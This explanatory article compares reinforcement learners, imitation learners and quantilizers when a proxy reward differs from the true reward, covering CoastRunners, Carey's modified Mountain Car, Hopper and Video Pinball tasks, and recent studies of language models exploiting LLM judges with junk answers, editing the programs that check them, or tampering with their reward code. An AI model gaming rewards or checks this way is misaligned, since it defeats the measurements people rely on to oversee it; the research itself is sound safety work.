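# Specification gaming when the observed reward differs from the true reward: quantilizers, imitation learning and plain reinforcement learning compared

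## What is specification gaming, and which three kinds of agent are compared?

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets a task's stated objective but not the intent of the person who set it. It is a common problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The reward usually stands in for something harder to write down, and a program that is good at collecting it will sometimes do so in ways its designer didn't intend. One response is to show the program how people do the task. The three kinds of agent compared here are a plain reinforcement learner, which learns from the reward alone; an imitation learner, which learns from human demonstrations alone; and a quantilizer, which learns from the demonstrations that earned the most reward.

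The standard example of specification gaming comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. They trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. Instead, the boat found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, the study at the centre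 of the comparison, instead describes the boat as circling to hit a single boost.

### Agents, policies and returns

The boat was a reinforcement learning agent, a program that acts in an environment and receives rewards. At each time step, the agent observes the current situation, or state, and takes an action, such as steering left. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a single number as its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a small grid world in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

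An episode is one run of a task from start to end, and its return is the sum of its rewards. A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its possible actions, in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. The purpose behind the rewards affects training only if the rewards reflect it.

As Everitt and colleagues point out, the standard framework assumes that the designer can assign rewards to states so that collecting the most reward amounts to completing the task. That assumption failed in CoastRunners, and describing what went wrong requires distinguishing more than one kind of reward.

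### Proxy reward, true reward and the gap between them

The proxy reward, written U, is the reward that the agent observes and trains on. Other names for it are explicit reward and observed reward. The true reward, U*, measures what the designer wants. Carey calls the difference between them the implicit reward, I, which gives

U* = U + I.

In his experiments these quantities are returns over a whole episode, and each depends on the policy the agent follows. A negative I means that the proxy overstates how well the agent did, and a positive I means that the proxy understates it. If I were the same for every policy, the gap would be harmless, because the policy with the highest proxy reward would still be the best one. The gap becomes harmful when I is strongly negative specifically for the policies with the highest U.

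A simplified boat race on a grid provides example values for the formula. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes language models with 7 and 14 billion parameters that were trained to steer the boat. Instead of completing laps, the models settled into moving back and forth over a single arrow tile, which gives a reward for movement in the marked direction. This is evidently the same exploit that a completely different kind of agent used in 2016. The models' proxy reward levelled off at about 22, while their true reward, which the researchers recorded separately, ended near 0, so the implicit reward was about −22. Completing laps could have earned a true reward of about 50.

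### What counts as gaming

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome" (*Specification gaming*, 2020). In the notation above, this means a high U with a low U*. Many researchers call this behaviour reward hacking.

Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming by April 2020. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of picking up the block and stacking it, which is fairly hard, the agent flipped it upside down, which raised the bottom face just as well. In another, human evaluators judged from camera images whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, and the agent learned to hover the hand between the camera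 and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. Learning the reward from human judgement is an obvious remedy for a badly written reward function, but here the learned reward also had a loophole.

In these cases, the specification is at fault. Krakovna and colleagues note that gaming is a good sign to someone who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm works, because the agent has found a new way to score. They also acknowledge that they have no objective way to tell an undesirable trick from a welcome surprise, such as Move 37, which the Go-playing program AlphaGo made against the champion Lee Sedol. An experiment can avoid this problem by fixing U* in advance and using a strange policy's score on U* to decide whether it is a trick or an insight.

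Everitt and colleagues use the term "reward tampering" for a related problem, in which the agent improperly influences the process that produces its reward, such as the code of the reward function, the feedback that trains it or the information that goes into it. Their definition excludes gaming, such as that of the CoastRunners boat, which exploited the scoring rule without changing it. Tampering would look more like a possibility they describe in some versions of Super Mario, where a bug lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could perhaps use this bug to set its score directly.

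Sources differ on whether specification gaming includes tampering. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) treats gaming and tampering as two sources of reward hacking, while Krakovna and colleagues list avoiding tampering among the challenges in solving specification gaming. The narrower sense, which excludes tampering, is more useful for comparing the three agents because Carey's tests all take place in simulators. Krakovna and colleagues observe that an agent inside a sandboxed simulator cannot affect its own task specification.

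An agent can also go wrong when the reward is correct, by learning a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that must visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even as its reward fell further and further below zero. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a simpler case in CoinRun, a platform game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

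These failures differ from gaming in their observed reward. The sphere-visiting agent lost reward as it misbehaved, so anyone monitoring the reward could have seen that something was wrong, whereas a gaming agent's observed reward is high. The remedies differ too. In CoinRun, more varied training levels made the wrong goal less likely, but variety would not obviously help in CoastRunners if the targets in the lagoon kept giving reward. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes gaming to an incorrect specification and goal misgeneralization to one that leaves several goals open.

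A single system can still show behavior from more than one category. The same work cites an experiment in which models trained in settings that rewarded small-scale gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, occasionally went on to tamper with the code of their own reward function.

### The three agents

The plain reinforcement learning agent receives the proxy reward and no demonstrations. It plays many episodes and shifts its policy towards behaviour that brings higher returns. Because no human example constrains it, it can discover methods no person would have tried, and where the proxy is accurate it may far exceed human performance. Where the proxy is inaccurate, the likely failure is specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues argue that even a slight misspecification may let a very good algorithm find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would have missed.

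The imitator receives demonstrations and no reward. A demonstration is a record of the situations a person encountered while doing the task and the action they took in each. Carey's imitators learn by behavioural cloning, which means that they learn to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation and then act on those predictions. They try to reproduce the base distribution, D, which is the probability that the demonstrators behave in each possible way. Clark and Amodei suggested learning from demonstrations as a remedy for CoastRunners, reasoning that the vast majority of people would try to complete the course. An imitator has no reward to game, although it will copy any gaming that its demonstrators did. Its performance also depends on their skill. It cannot tell a good run from a bad one, and because it learns from a limited sample of runs, it may well perform worse than they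 do.

The quantilizer receives both the demonstrations and the proxy reward. It ranks the demonstrations by proxy reward and imitates only the top fraction q. With 400 demonstrations and q = 0.25, it would imitate the 100 with the highest proxy reward. With q = 1, it imitates every demonstration, just as the imitation learner does, while a very small q leaves only the highest-scoring behaviour that any demonstrator produced. The hope is that the proxy is good enough to distinguish skilful people from clumsy ones, and that imitating only what people did excludes the exploits that only an optimizer would find.

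A quantilizer's expected failure is a mixture of the other two agents' failures. It can outperform the average demonstrator, but it can't do much better than the best one. Ranking by the proxy also favours demonstrators who gamed it. Suppose that one CoastRunners player in a hundred circled the lagoon, and that those players had the highest scores. A perfect imitator would circle the lagoon in about one run in a hundred. A quantilizer would do so in one run in ten with q = 0.1, and in every run with q = 0.01.

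That multiplication has a limit, which is the design's main theoretical attraction. *New paper*, a 2015 announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, states that for hidden costs in general, the expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that of relying on the base distribution. How reassuring this is depends on the base distribution, since ten times a negligible cost may be acceptable but ten times a serious one probably isn't.

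### Why true reward is the yardstick

The three agents must be compared on true reward, because that is what the designer cares about. Comparing them on proxy reward would favor the plain reinforcement learner, which is trained to maximize it. For example, the boat that never finished the race still scored 20% higher than human players.

Designers train the agent on a reward that differs from the true reward, U*, because in most practical tasks nobody has U* in a form that a program could compute. Clark and Amodei write that it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what one wants an agent to do, and that designers frequently use imperfect proxies that are easy to measure instead.

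An experimenter who wants to study the gap between observed and true reward therefore has to create it deliberately. The usual method is to choose a task with a good measure of success, give the agent a worse one to learn from, and use the good one only for evaluation. In two of Carey's three tasks, the true reward is the task's built-in score and the proxy is a substitute that he chose.

When the true reward is withheld, an agent can learn about it only from the demonstrations. Carey reasons that a good teacher may leave part of what she wants out of the reward, but must then show it in her behaviour. Only the imitator and the quantilizer see this behaviour, so any advantage they have over the plain reinforcement learner on true reward depends on the demonstrators having pursued the designer's real aim.

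### Where the comparison comes from

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in 2015. *Quantilization*, a topic page on the online forum LessWrong, dates her first post on the subject to 28 September of that year. Her paper, *Quantilizers: A safer alternative to maximizers for limited optimization*, followed at a workshop on AI, ethics and society, which dblp's *AAAI Workshop* page lists as held in Phoenix, Arizona, on 13 February 2016.

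Taylor was concerned with systems much more powerful than game-playing programs. In her abstract, she imagines an agent tasked with winning money on the stock market that has no regard for whether it accidentally causes a crash. She proposed that such an agent should pick at random from the top few percent of some distribution of actions, ranked by expected utility. The distribution might reflect how likely a human would be to take each action. In its announcement, MIRI described the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, and acknowledged the idea's limits, above all its strong dependence on the choice of distribution.

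The proposal was theoretical, and so was much of the work that followed. Vanessa Kosoy, for instance, published two posts in April 2018 on quantilizing in tasks that involve a sequence of decisions. Carey wrote a forum post in February 2019 on when to use quantilization, and his study that year applied the method to human demonstrations. Taylor's agent draws an action from a distribution it already has, while Carey's quantilizer has to learn its behaviour from a finite set of recorded runs, which introduces errors that the theory leaves out.

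He modified three standard tasks and ran all three kinds of agent on each modified version. In Mountain Car a car climbs a hill, in Hopper a one-legged robot hops, and in Video Pinball a player keeps a pinball in play. He states in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but in the results section he reports a clear gain over plain imitation only in Hopper.

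## How is an environment built so that its observed reward can be exploited?

Carey's modified tasks follow a method that DeepMind researchers had set out two years earlier. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of small environments on grids of at most ten by ten cells and gave each one two scoring rules. The reward function corresponds to the proxy reward, and the performance function, which the agent never sees, corresponds to the true reward. Leike and colleagues call it a robustness problem when the two rules coincide and a specification problem when they differ.

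To make the observed reward differ from the true reward, experimenters usually keep a task's own score as the true reward and train the agent on a substitute. They can also use the score as the observed reward and subtract a penalty for some behaviour they dislike to get the true reward. Either way, they have to check that an agent can raise the observed reward without doing the task, since otherwise there is nothing to exploit. It also helps to train the same learner on the true reward. If it fails even then, it was probably never capable of the task, and we can learn little about the observed reward from its failure there.

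Leike and colleagues concede that their set-up may seem unfair, because they judge the agent on something it can't observe. They reply that safety-critical systems are likely to end up in the same position. They also expected standard agents to fail their specification problems, since these agents have no mechanism for dealing with a hidden objective. A plain reinforcement learner's low true reward in a purpose-built environment is therefore partly a result of the environment's design, so the results of other kinds of agent in the same environment are more informative.

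### Mountain Car-RR

In Mountain Car, a car starts near the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on top of the right-hand hill. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* documents the standard version in the library that succeeded OpenAI Gym, which Carey used. The car's position x runs from −1.2 to 0.6. It starts at rest somewhere between −0.6 and −0.4, and the flag stands at 0.5. At each time step the driver accelerates left, accelerates right or coasts, and the car's velocity changes by

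0.001a − 0.0025 cos(3x),

where a is −1, 0 or 1 depending on the driver's choice. The second term is gravity. On the steepest part of the right-hand slope it pulls back two and a half times as hard as the engine can push, so the car has to swing back and forth to build up speed. The score is −1 per time step, and an episode ends when the car reaches the flag or after 200 steps. A driver who needs 120 steps scores −120, and one who never arrives scores −200.

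Carey kept this score as the true reward. (The "RR" in his environments' names stands for "robust reward".) The proxy is the car's rightward position at each step, summed over the episode. It seems sensible because the flag is on the right, and for most of the task it favors the right behavior. A car that idles in the valley collects about −0.5 per step, while one that climbs the right-hand hill collects a positive amount.

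Reaching the flag ends the episode and stops the proxy reward, so a driver collects more of it by staying just short of the flag. The formula above implies that the slope beyond a position of about 0.39 is flat enough for the engine to overcome gravity, so a careful driver can hover between there and the flag. The table below compares three drivers using round numbers. It assumes that the car's average position is −0.4 while it builds up speed and 0.45 while it hovers.

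| Driver | Steps | Proxy reward U | True reward U* | Implicit reward I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idles in the valley | 200 | −100 | −200 | −100 |
| Reaches the flag at step 120 | 120 | −48 | −120 | −72 |
| Hovers below the flag from step 120 | 200 | −12 | −200 | −188 |

The proxy correctly gives more reward to the driver who finishes than to the one who idles, but it gives the most to the driver who hovers, although hovering earns no more true reward than never leaving the valley. An agent that Carey trained on the proxy behaved much like the hovering driver, staying on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish.

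That agent learned with SARSA, a fairly simple method that estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation. Carey chose it because it performs well when it trains on the true reward. A deep Q-learner, which makes similar estimates with a neural network, got stuck on this task even with the true reward. Because SARSA can learn to reach the flag, its failure to do so in Mountain Car-RR is reasonable evidence of gaming rather than an inability to learn the task.

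### Hopper-RR

Hopper is a two-dimensional simulated robot with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot. The agent makes it hop forward by applying torque at three joints. In the standard scoring, described in Gymnasium's *Hopper*, the robot earns a fixed reward for every time step it stays upright and a reward for forward movement, minus a small deduction for large torques. By default, an episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps. Carey summarizes the true reward as the duration of the episode plus the distance travelled, so a run has to be long to score well.

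Carey's proxy reward is the average forward lean at the ankle, measured as the angle between the lower leg and the foot in radians. The agent receives it once, at the end of the episode. Forward lean is a reasonable proxy because designers of walking controllers sometimes reward it to encourage a better gait, and because the human players' runs that Carey collected tended to have a higher true reward when they had more lean.

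The reinforcement learning agent leaned forward and fell over. This earned a high proxy reward because the proxy is the average lean, which doesn't depend on how long the run lasts. Suppose one robot leans at 0.6 radians for 20 steps and then hits the ground, while another hops for the full 1,000 steps with an average lean of 0.2 radians. The first gets three times the proxy reward of the second, but roughly a fiftieth of the true reward. If Carey had summed the lean over time steps, as he did with position in Mountain Car-RR, the agent would have lost nearly all of its potential proxy reward by falling.

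The car gains observed reward by never letting the episode end, while the robot loses none by ending it early. Both loopholes come from how the environment converts a momentary signal into a total, and neither is visible in the description of the proxy alone ("go right", "lean forward").

### Video Pinball-RR

Carey's third environment is an Atari game with a known trick. A player can trap the ball between the bumpers at the upper right of the table and keep it there indefinitely by nudging the table. Carey calls this a clever solution but supposes that the designer wants a high score without it.

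The proxy is the ordinary game score. The true reward is

U* = U − λ × (share of time the ball spends between the bumpers),

where λ is a number of zero or more that expresses how strongly the designer objects to the trick. A hand-written function detects whether the ball is in the forbidden area. The trick pays because a trapped ball goes on scoring and is in no danger of dropping out of play. Carey's reinforcement learner for this game, a deep learning agent called Rainbow, duly found it.

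How bad trapping the ball is depends entirely on λ. With λ = 0, the observed and true rewards are the same, and with a small λ a designer would still be happy to see the ball trapped. *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset* (Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017), the collection of human play from which Carey took his demonstrations, reports a best human score of 67,150 for Video Pinball in its first release and 367,824 for a deep reinforcement learning agent. If an agent reached the second score with the ball trapped throughout, λ would have to exceed 300,000 before the agent's true reward fell below that of the best human run. Carey does not state the value of λ he used, so the size of the gap in this environment is hard to judge.

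### Swapping a reward and subtracting a penalty

Mountain Car-RR and Hopper-RR replace the reward with a different signal, whereas Video Pinball-RR keeps the original reward and subtracts a penalty. In Video Pinball-RR, the implicit reward, I = U* − U, is minus λ times a share of time, so it is known in advance that I is never positive and that the game score can overstate, but not understate, how well an agent has done.

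After a swap, nothing in the design puts a ceiling on the implicit reward. Hopper-RR is the clearer case because its two rewards are in different units. The robot that falls after 20 steps has a true reward of about 20 and a proxy reward of 0.6, so its implicit reward is about +19. The robot that hops for 1,000 steps has an implicit reward above +1,000. The proxy understates both runs, but it understates the good one by far more. In Mountain Car-RR, the implicit reward at each step is −1 − x, which is slightly positive when the car is at the far left. Carey treats the implicit reward as unbounded in both environments. The limit on episode length does impose a maximum (at most 40 over an episode of Mountain Car), but this is a by-product of the simulator, and a designer wouldn't know it for a new task. The lack of a designed ceiling matters because the quantilizer's theoretical guarantee requires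 a ceiling on the implicit reward.

More recent work adds a bonus to the proxy reward. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) does this with three standard simulated robots. In Reacher, which involves steering a jointed arm, a hidden button gives a one-off bonus of 50 points once the arm has spent 15 consecutive frames in a small region. In Ant and HalfCheetah, the bonus imitates a faulty sensor. The agent receives it when the Ant combines a hard impact with forward speed, or when the HalfCheetah runs fast with its front end low. The true reward leaves the bonus out, so the implicit reward is minus the bonus and again can't exceed zero, just as if the experimenter had recorded a penalty that the agent didn't receive.

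Opryshko and colleagues also built a control for one of their gridworlds. In the original version, the agent should push a box upwards, but it can collect an extra 5 points by pressing a cell at the bottom, and doing so repeatedly moves the box down. In the control, the agent can collect the same 5 points without interfering with the box. Only testing in both versions can show whether a safeguard blocks unfamiliar rewards even when they don't interfere with the task.

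### Osei's cleaning robot

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives the most complete small example of such an environment. It uses a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and one disposal bin. A cleaning robot can move in four directions, vacuum or cover. Vacuuming picks up the dirt in the robot's cell, or empties the robot if it is standing on the bin. Covering puts a rug over the dirt. The robot can carry only one unit of dirt at a time, and an episode lasts 40 steps.

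A cheap sensor supplies the proxy reward by counting the cells that don't look dirty, so it can't distinguish a clean floor from a covered one. The sensor leaves out the bin, and its reading starts at 20 and can rise to 24. The true reward is the number of units of dirt the robot delivers to the bin, which can be at most 4. The reading rises when the robot picks up dirt, and delivering the dirt doesn't raise it further. A trip to the bin helps the proxy reward only by emptying the robot so that it can pick up the next unit, and a robot with rugs can cover the dirt instead.

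Before training anything, Osei checked that the proxy and true rewards could differ by writing two policies by hand and running each on 20 random layouts. The "exploiter" covers any dirt it stands on, and the "honest" policy always takes dirt to the bin. Their average final proxy rewards were nearly the same, at 24.0 for the exploiter and 23.9 for the honest policy, but their average true rewards were 0.0 and 3.6.

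Osei then trained a deep Q-network for 500 episodes with a reward based on changes in the sensor reading. To speed up learning, the agent also received a small extra reward for moving towards the nearest dirt, or towards the bin if it was carrying dirt. Extra rewards of this form are known not to change which policy is best. The true reward stayed near zero throughout training. In the final run, the robot covered two patches of dirt and delivered none, and Osei reports a proxy reward of 23 and a true reward of 0.

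The figure of 23 doesn't fit the rest of the account. Two covered patches should raise the reading from 20 to 22, and Osei elsewhere gives the rise as 2. A third patch that the robot picked up but never delivered would explain the discrepancy, but it would also change other figures Osei reports for the same run. Either way, it is too strong to say that the agent gamed the proxy "completely", because the robot dealt with only two or three of the four patches, none of them usefully.

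#### An exact account of the gap

What distinguishes this study is that Osei can say exactly how large the gap is in every episode. She defines a cost, C, which goes up by 1 each time the robot covers dirt, and by 1 more if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Writing U for the rise in the sensor reading over the episode, she shows that

U = U* + C.

The proof goes through what can happen to a single patch of dirt.

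| What happens to the dirt | U | U* | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot delivers it to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot picks it up but never delivers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, U is the sum of U* and C, and adding up the four patches gives the identity. Osei's sketch omits the last row, which contributes nothing. The identity requires that the robot carry at most one unit at a time. If it could carry several, it might finish with three on board, and the final charge of 1 would be too small. In the notation used for Carey's environments, C is the negative of the implicit reward.

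Osei used this cost to train a second agent, whose reward was the proxy minus twice the cost. Covering a patch now lost the robot a point overall. After 800 episodes, the robot covered nothing in its final run and left one patch untouched. The run had a proxy reward of 23 and a true reward of 2. Its cost was 1, and since the robot covered nothing, it must have ended the episode with one undelivered unit on board. Osei's description of the policy as free of both concealment and abandonment is therefore wrong about abandonment.

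The improvement from 0 to 2 is difficult to attribute to the penalty alone. The penalized agent trained for 300 more episodes, and Osei says she also gave it 20 episodes of demonstrations by the honest policy, which made up half of every training batch. She explains that random exploration finds covering easily, because it takes a single action, but is unlikely to find the sequence of fetching dirt and taking it to the bin. In an earlier version, newer experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the agent's memory, and its true reward fell back towards that of the unpenalized agent. This suggests that much of the improvement came from the demonstrations. Osei reports no agent trained on the true reward, so the unpenalized agent may have delivered little because it seldom came across a delivery while exploring, and not because of the reward it was trained on.

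The penalty also requires the designer to know the exploit. Osei writes that the agent never receives the true reward during training, but the identity she gives implies that it nearly does. If we ignore the supplement for movement and the discounting of later rewards, the proxy minus the cost equals the true reward, and the proxy minus twice the cost equals the true reward minus 1 for each act of gaming. A designer who can write down this cost could have written down the true reward and wouldn't have needed the sensor. The method would be more useful where a designer can recognize every kind of cheating but can't recognize success.

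Osei also derives a guarantee that if some rule kept the cost of an episode at or below K, the true reward could never be more than K below the proxy. She didn't train an agent under such a rule, and the guarantee is weaker than it may appear because a robot that never moves also satisfies it. Both trained agents learned and acted on a single layout of dirt, bin and starting position. Osei doesn't claim that the results carry over to other layouts, although the hand-written policies suggest that the gap between the proxy and the true reward does.

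### What a good test needs

The agent must be able to find the exploit. If the plain reinforcement learner never finds it, the agent will look safe only for that reason. Opryshko and colleagues note that undirected exploration quickly discovers the exploits in gridworlds but is unlikely to trigger the ones they added to the simulated robots. Language models can also be slow to find exploits. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, hid the solutions to text-based games in files that the models could open, and found that models often played several games before they looked. An exploit can also be too easy compared with the task, as with Osei's rugs. Carey's check with SARSA addresses this problem, and Opryshko and colleagues made the check more systematic by training a version of every learner on the true reward.

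The experimenter also needs a true reward that can be measured, preferably without ambiguity. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) require that the two rewards be able to diverge and that the true one be easy to compute exactly. Their environment is an arithmetic puzzle in which a language model can edit both its answer and the program that checks it. The proxy is whether the program reports success, and the true reward is whether the sum is right. Roth and colleagues instead have the environment record each use of a planted exploit, which gives a definite count of cheating, but only of the kinds the designer planted. The true reward should also measure performance on the task, because otherwise the best policy in many safety tests would be to do nothing. Leike and colleagues built theirs so that an agent that does nothing, and is therefore perfectly safe, can still score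 below one that does the task unsafely.

When a comparison includes imitators and quantilizers, the demonstrators matter as much as the environment. They should seldom use the exploit, since both kinds of agent can copy it. Carey himself played all 901 Mountain Car runs and 1,462 of the 3,835 Hopper runs, and a student volunteer played the remaining Hopper runs. Members of the public played the 380 Video Pinball runs on a website that Kurin and colleagues had set up. The site showed players how their score compared with the best human score and a deep reinforcement learning agent's score, so they were pursuing the game score, which is the proxy. If they avoided the bumper trick, it was probably because they hadn't found it or couldn't keep it up, not because they shared the preference that Carey later ascribed to the designer.

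How rare cheating needs to be in the demonstrations depends on how they are used afterwards. Khalifa and colleagues trained language models on 15,599 worked examples, of which about 1.2 percent cheated. They had kept every example that earned the proxy reward, which cheating examples do by definition. Several models that did not cheat under reinforcement learning alone did cheat when they were first trained on these examples, and one cheated in over 96 percent of its final attempts.

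A quantilizer also needs a proxy that separates skilled demonstrations from clumsy ones. The lean in Hopper-RR does this to some extent. The sensor in Osei's grid would not, because the honest and dishonest policies have almost the same reading, and ranking by proxy would put the dishonest one slightly higher. The score in Video Pinball is a doubtful guide to skill because a high-scoring run may owe a good deal to luck. Kurin and colleagues found that an agent pressing buttons at random averaged 30,368 points, nearly half of the best human score in their first release.

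## When does a plain reinforcement learner game its reward, and when does it not?

A plain reinforcement learner can game its reward when the proxy reward differs from the true reward, but it doesn't always do so. The agent has to try the exploit during training, and the exploit has to earn more proxy reward than the agent's current behavior.

### How training finds an exploit

Most reinforcement learning methods repeat a simple cycle. The agent tries something, with some randomness in its choices, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned more than usual. For an agent that chooses among a few whole behaviours, one common version of the update changes its preference for each behaviour in proportion to

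p × (U − Ū),

where p is the probability that the agent currently chooses the behaviour, U is the proxy reward the behaviour earns, and Ū is the agent's current average proxy reward. The true reward doesn't appear anywhere in this expression.

In a hypothetical boat race, idling earns a proxy reward of 0, finishing earns 10 and circling for points earns 15. Finishing also earns a true reward of 10, while the other two earn none. The table gives the update at three stages of training, using made-up probabilities.

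| Behaviour | U | Early: p | Early: update | Middle: p | Middle: update | Late: p | Late: update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idling | 0 | 0.89 | −1.02 | 0.01 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Finishing | 10 | 0.10 | +0.89 | 0.98 | +0.05 | 0.90 | −0.45 |
| Circling | 15 | 0.01 | +0.14 | 0.01 | +0.05 | 0.10 | +0.45 |

Early on, finishing gets a bigger boost than circling because the agent tries it ten times as often, so the proxy and true rewards rise together. Once the agent finishes nearly every race, finishing earns only about the average proxy reward, while the rare episodes of circling earn more. Later, finishing earns less than the average, and each update makes it rarer. By then the average true reward has risen from 1.0 to 9.8 and fallen back to 9.0, and it will keep falling towards 0 if training continues. Agents that estimate the value of each action, such as the SARSA agent in Carey's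 Mountain Car, use a different calculation, but they too learn only from the proxy reward of what they have tried.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this account on a small language model that was learning to solve maths problems. A second language model, the judge, supplied the reward by deciding whether each answer was correct. Such judges sometimes accept junk, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". Before training, they measured how often the model produced each of 14 kinds of junk and how often the judge accepted it, and multiplied the two rates. The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the kind of junk with the highest product. Choosing the kind the judge accepted most often would have given the right prediction in 6 of these runs, and choosing the kind the model produced most often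 would have done so in only 2.

The timing also fits, because exploitation began sooner when the product was higher, in almost exactly inverse proportion. This would follow if an exploit took hold after a roughly fixed number of rewards, although the actual number varied from 234 to 804.

### When training leaves an exploit alone

An agent can't learn from an exploit it never tries. Lyu and colleagues had to add examples of junk to the model's preliminary training to get it to exploit the judge. The original model had produced the 14 kinds of junk in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and in three runs without the added examples, it didn't exploit the judge in 300 training steps.

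However, an exploit's rarity may only delay its discovery. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), language models began to exploit judges' known biases anywhere from step 68 to step 478. They were slower to exploit biases less related to performing the task well, presumably because ordinary progress seldom led to them. By this reasoning, the exploit in Mountain Car-RR is easy to find, since a car learning to reach the flag has to pass through the area where hovering earns reward.

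A low initial rate of gaming does not reliably indicate safety. *SimHack* (2026) reports that the same starting policy can begin to game its reward at very different times under different training recipes, and that a policy with a higher initial rate doesn't necessarily start sooner. This is compatible with the results of Lyu and colleagues, who kept the recipe nearly constant and compared exploits within each run.

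An agent may also try the exploit and drop it because the intended behaviour earns more proxy reward. If circling in the boat race earned 8 instead of 15, that would be below the agent's average reward once it finished most of its races, and further training would remove the circling.

An agent that can already do the task can have less to gain from an exploit, even if the intended behaviour earns only the same reward. Lyu and colleagues used a training method that has the model answer each problem eight times and compares the rewards within the group. If a junk answer is the only one of the eight that the judge accepts, it gets an update of about +2.5 by their formula. If the judge also accepts five other answers, the junk answer gets only about +0.5. They found exploitation only on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and not on easy ones,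 which it had solved five to seven times.

Finally, a plain reinforcement learner may avoid gaming its reward if training stops early enough. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that true reward commonly rises and then falls as an agent optimizes a proxy. It treats reward functions as vectors and measures the difference between two of them as an angle. A designer who knows an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward can calculate when to stop so that no true reward within that limit has begun to fall. This can mean stopping too early, because the actual true reward might have kept rising.

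The true reward need not have a single peak in general, but *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that it has at most one turning point for certain methods that select among a language model's outputs. The true reward may also keep rising or keep falling as the selection becomes stronger. A designer who can't measure the true reward can't tell which is happening.

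### How often can a proxy be safe to maximize?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set aside how agents learn and asked whether improving a policy by the proxy could ever make it worse by the true reward. They call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

U(π′) > U(π) and U*(π′) < U*(π),

where U and U* are expected returns. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable.

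"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable.

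If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, leaving out only the kitchen, the pair is unhackable unless the robot can choose at random which rooms to clean. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time has an expected proxy reward of 0.5 and an expected true reward of 1.5. Switching to always cleaning just the attic raises the proxy reward to 1 but lowers the true reward to 1.

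Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a pair of rewards is unhackable in only two cases. Either the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, or one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value. The abstract includes only the second case.

The proof relies on expected return being a weighted sum of rewards, in which the reward for each state-action pair is weighted by how often the policy visits that pair. If the agent can adjust its action probabilities freely, it can shift these visit counts a little in any direction the environment allows. Unless the two rewards agree on every such shift, some shift raises one return and lowers the other. The result also holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because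 small shifts are still possible within these sets.

The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the agent can reach every state, and that the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action. Carey's Hopper-RR and Video Pinball-RR, as he describes them, don't satisfy the last assumption, because the average lean and the share of time between the bumpers depend on the whole episode. But we can tell that his rewards are hackable without the theorem, since an exploit that scores higher than some honest policy on the proxy and lower on the true reward is enough to make the pair hackable.

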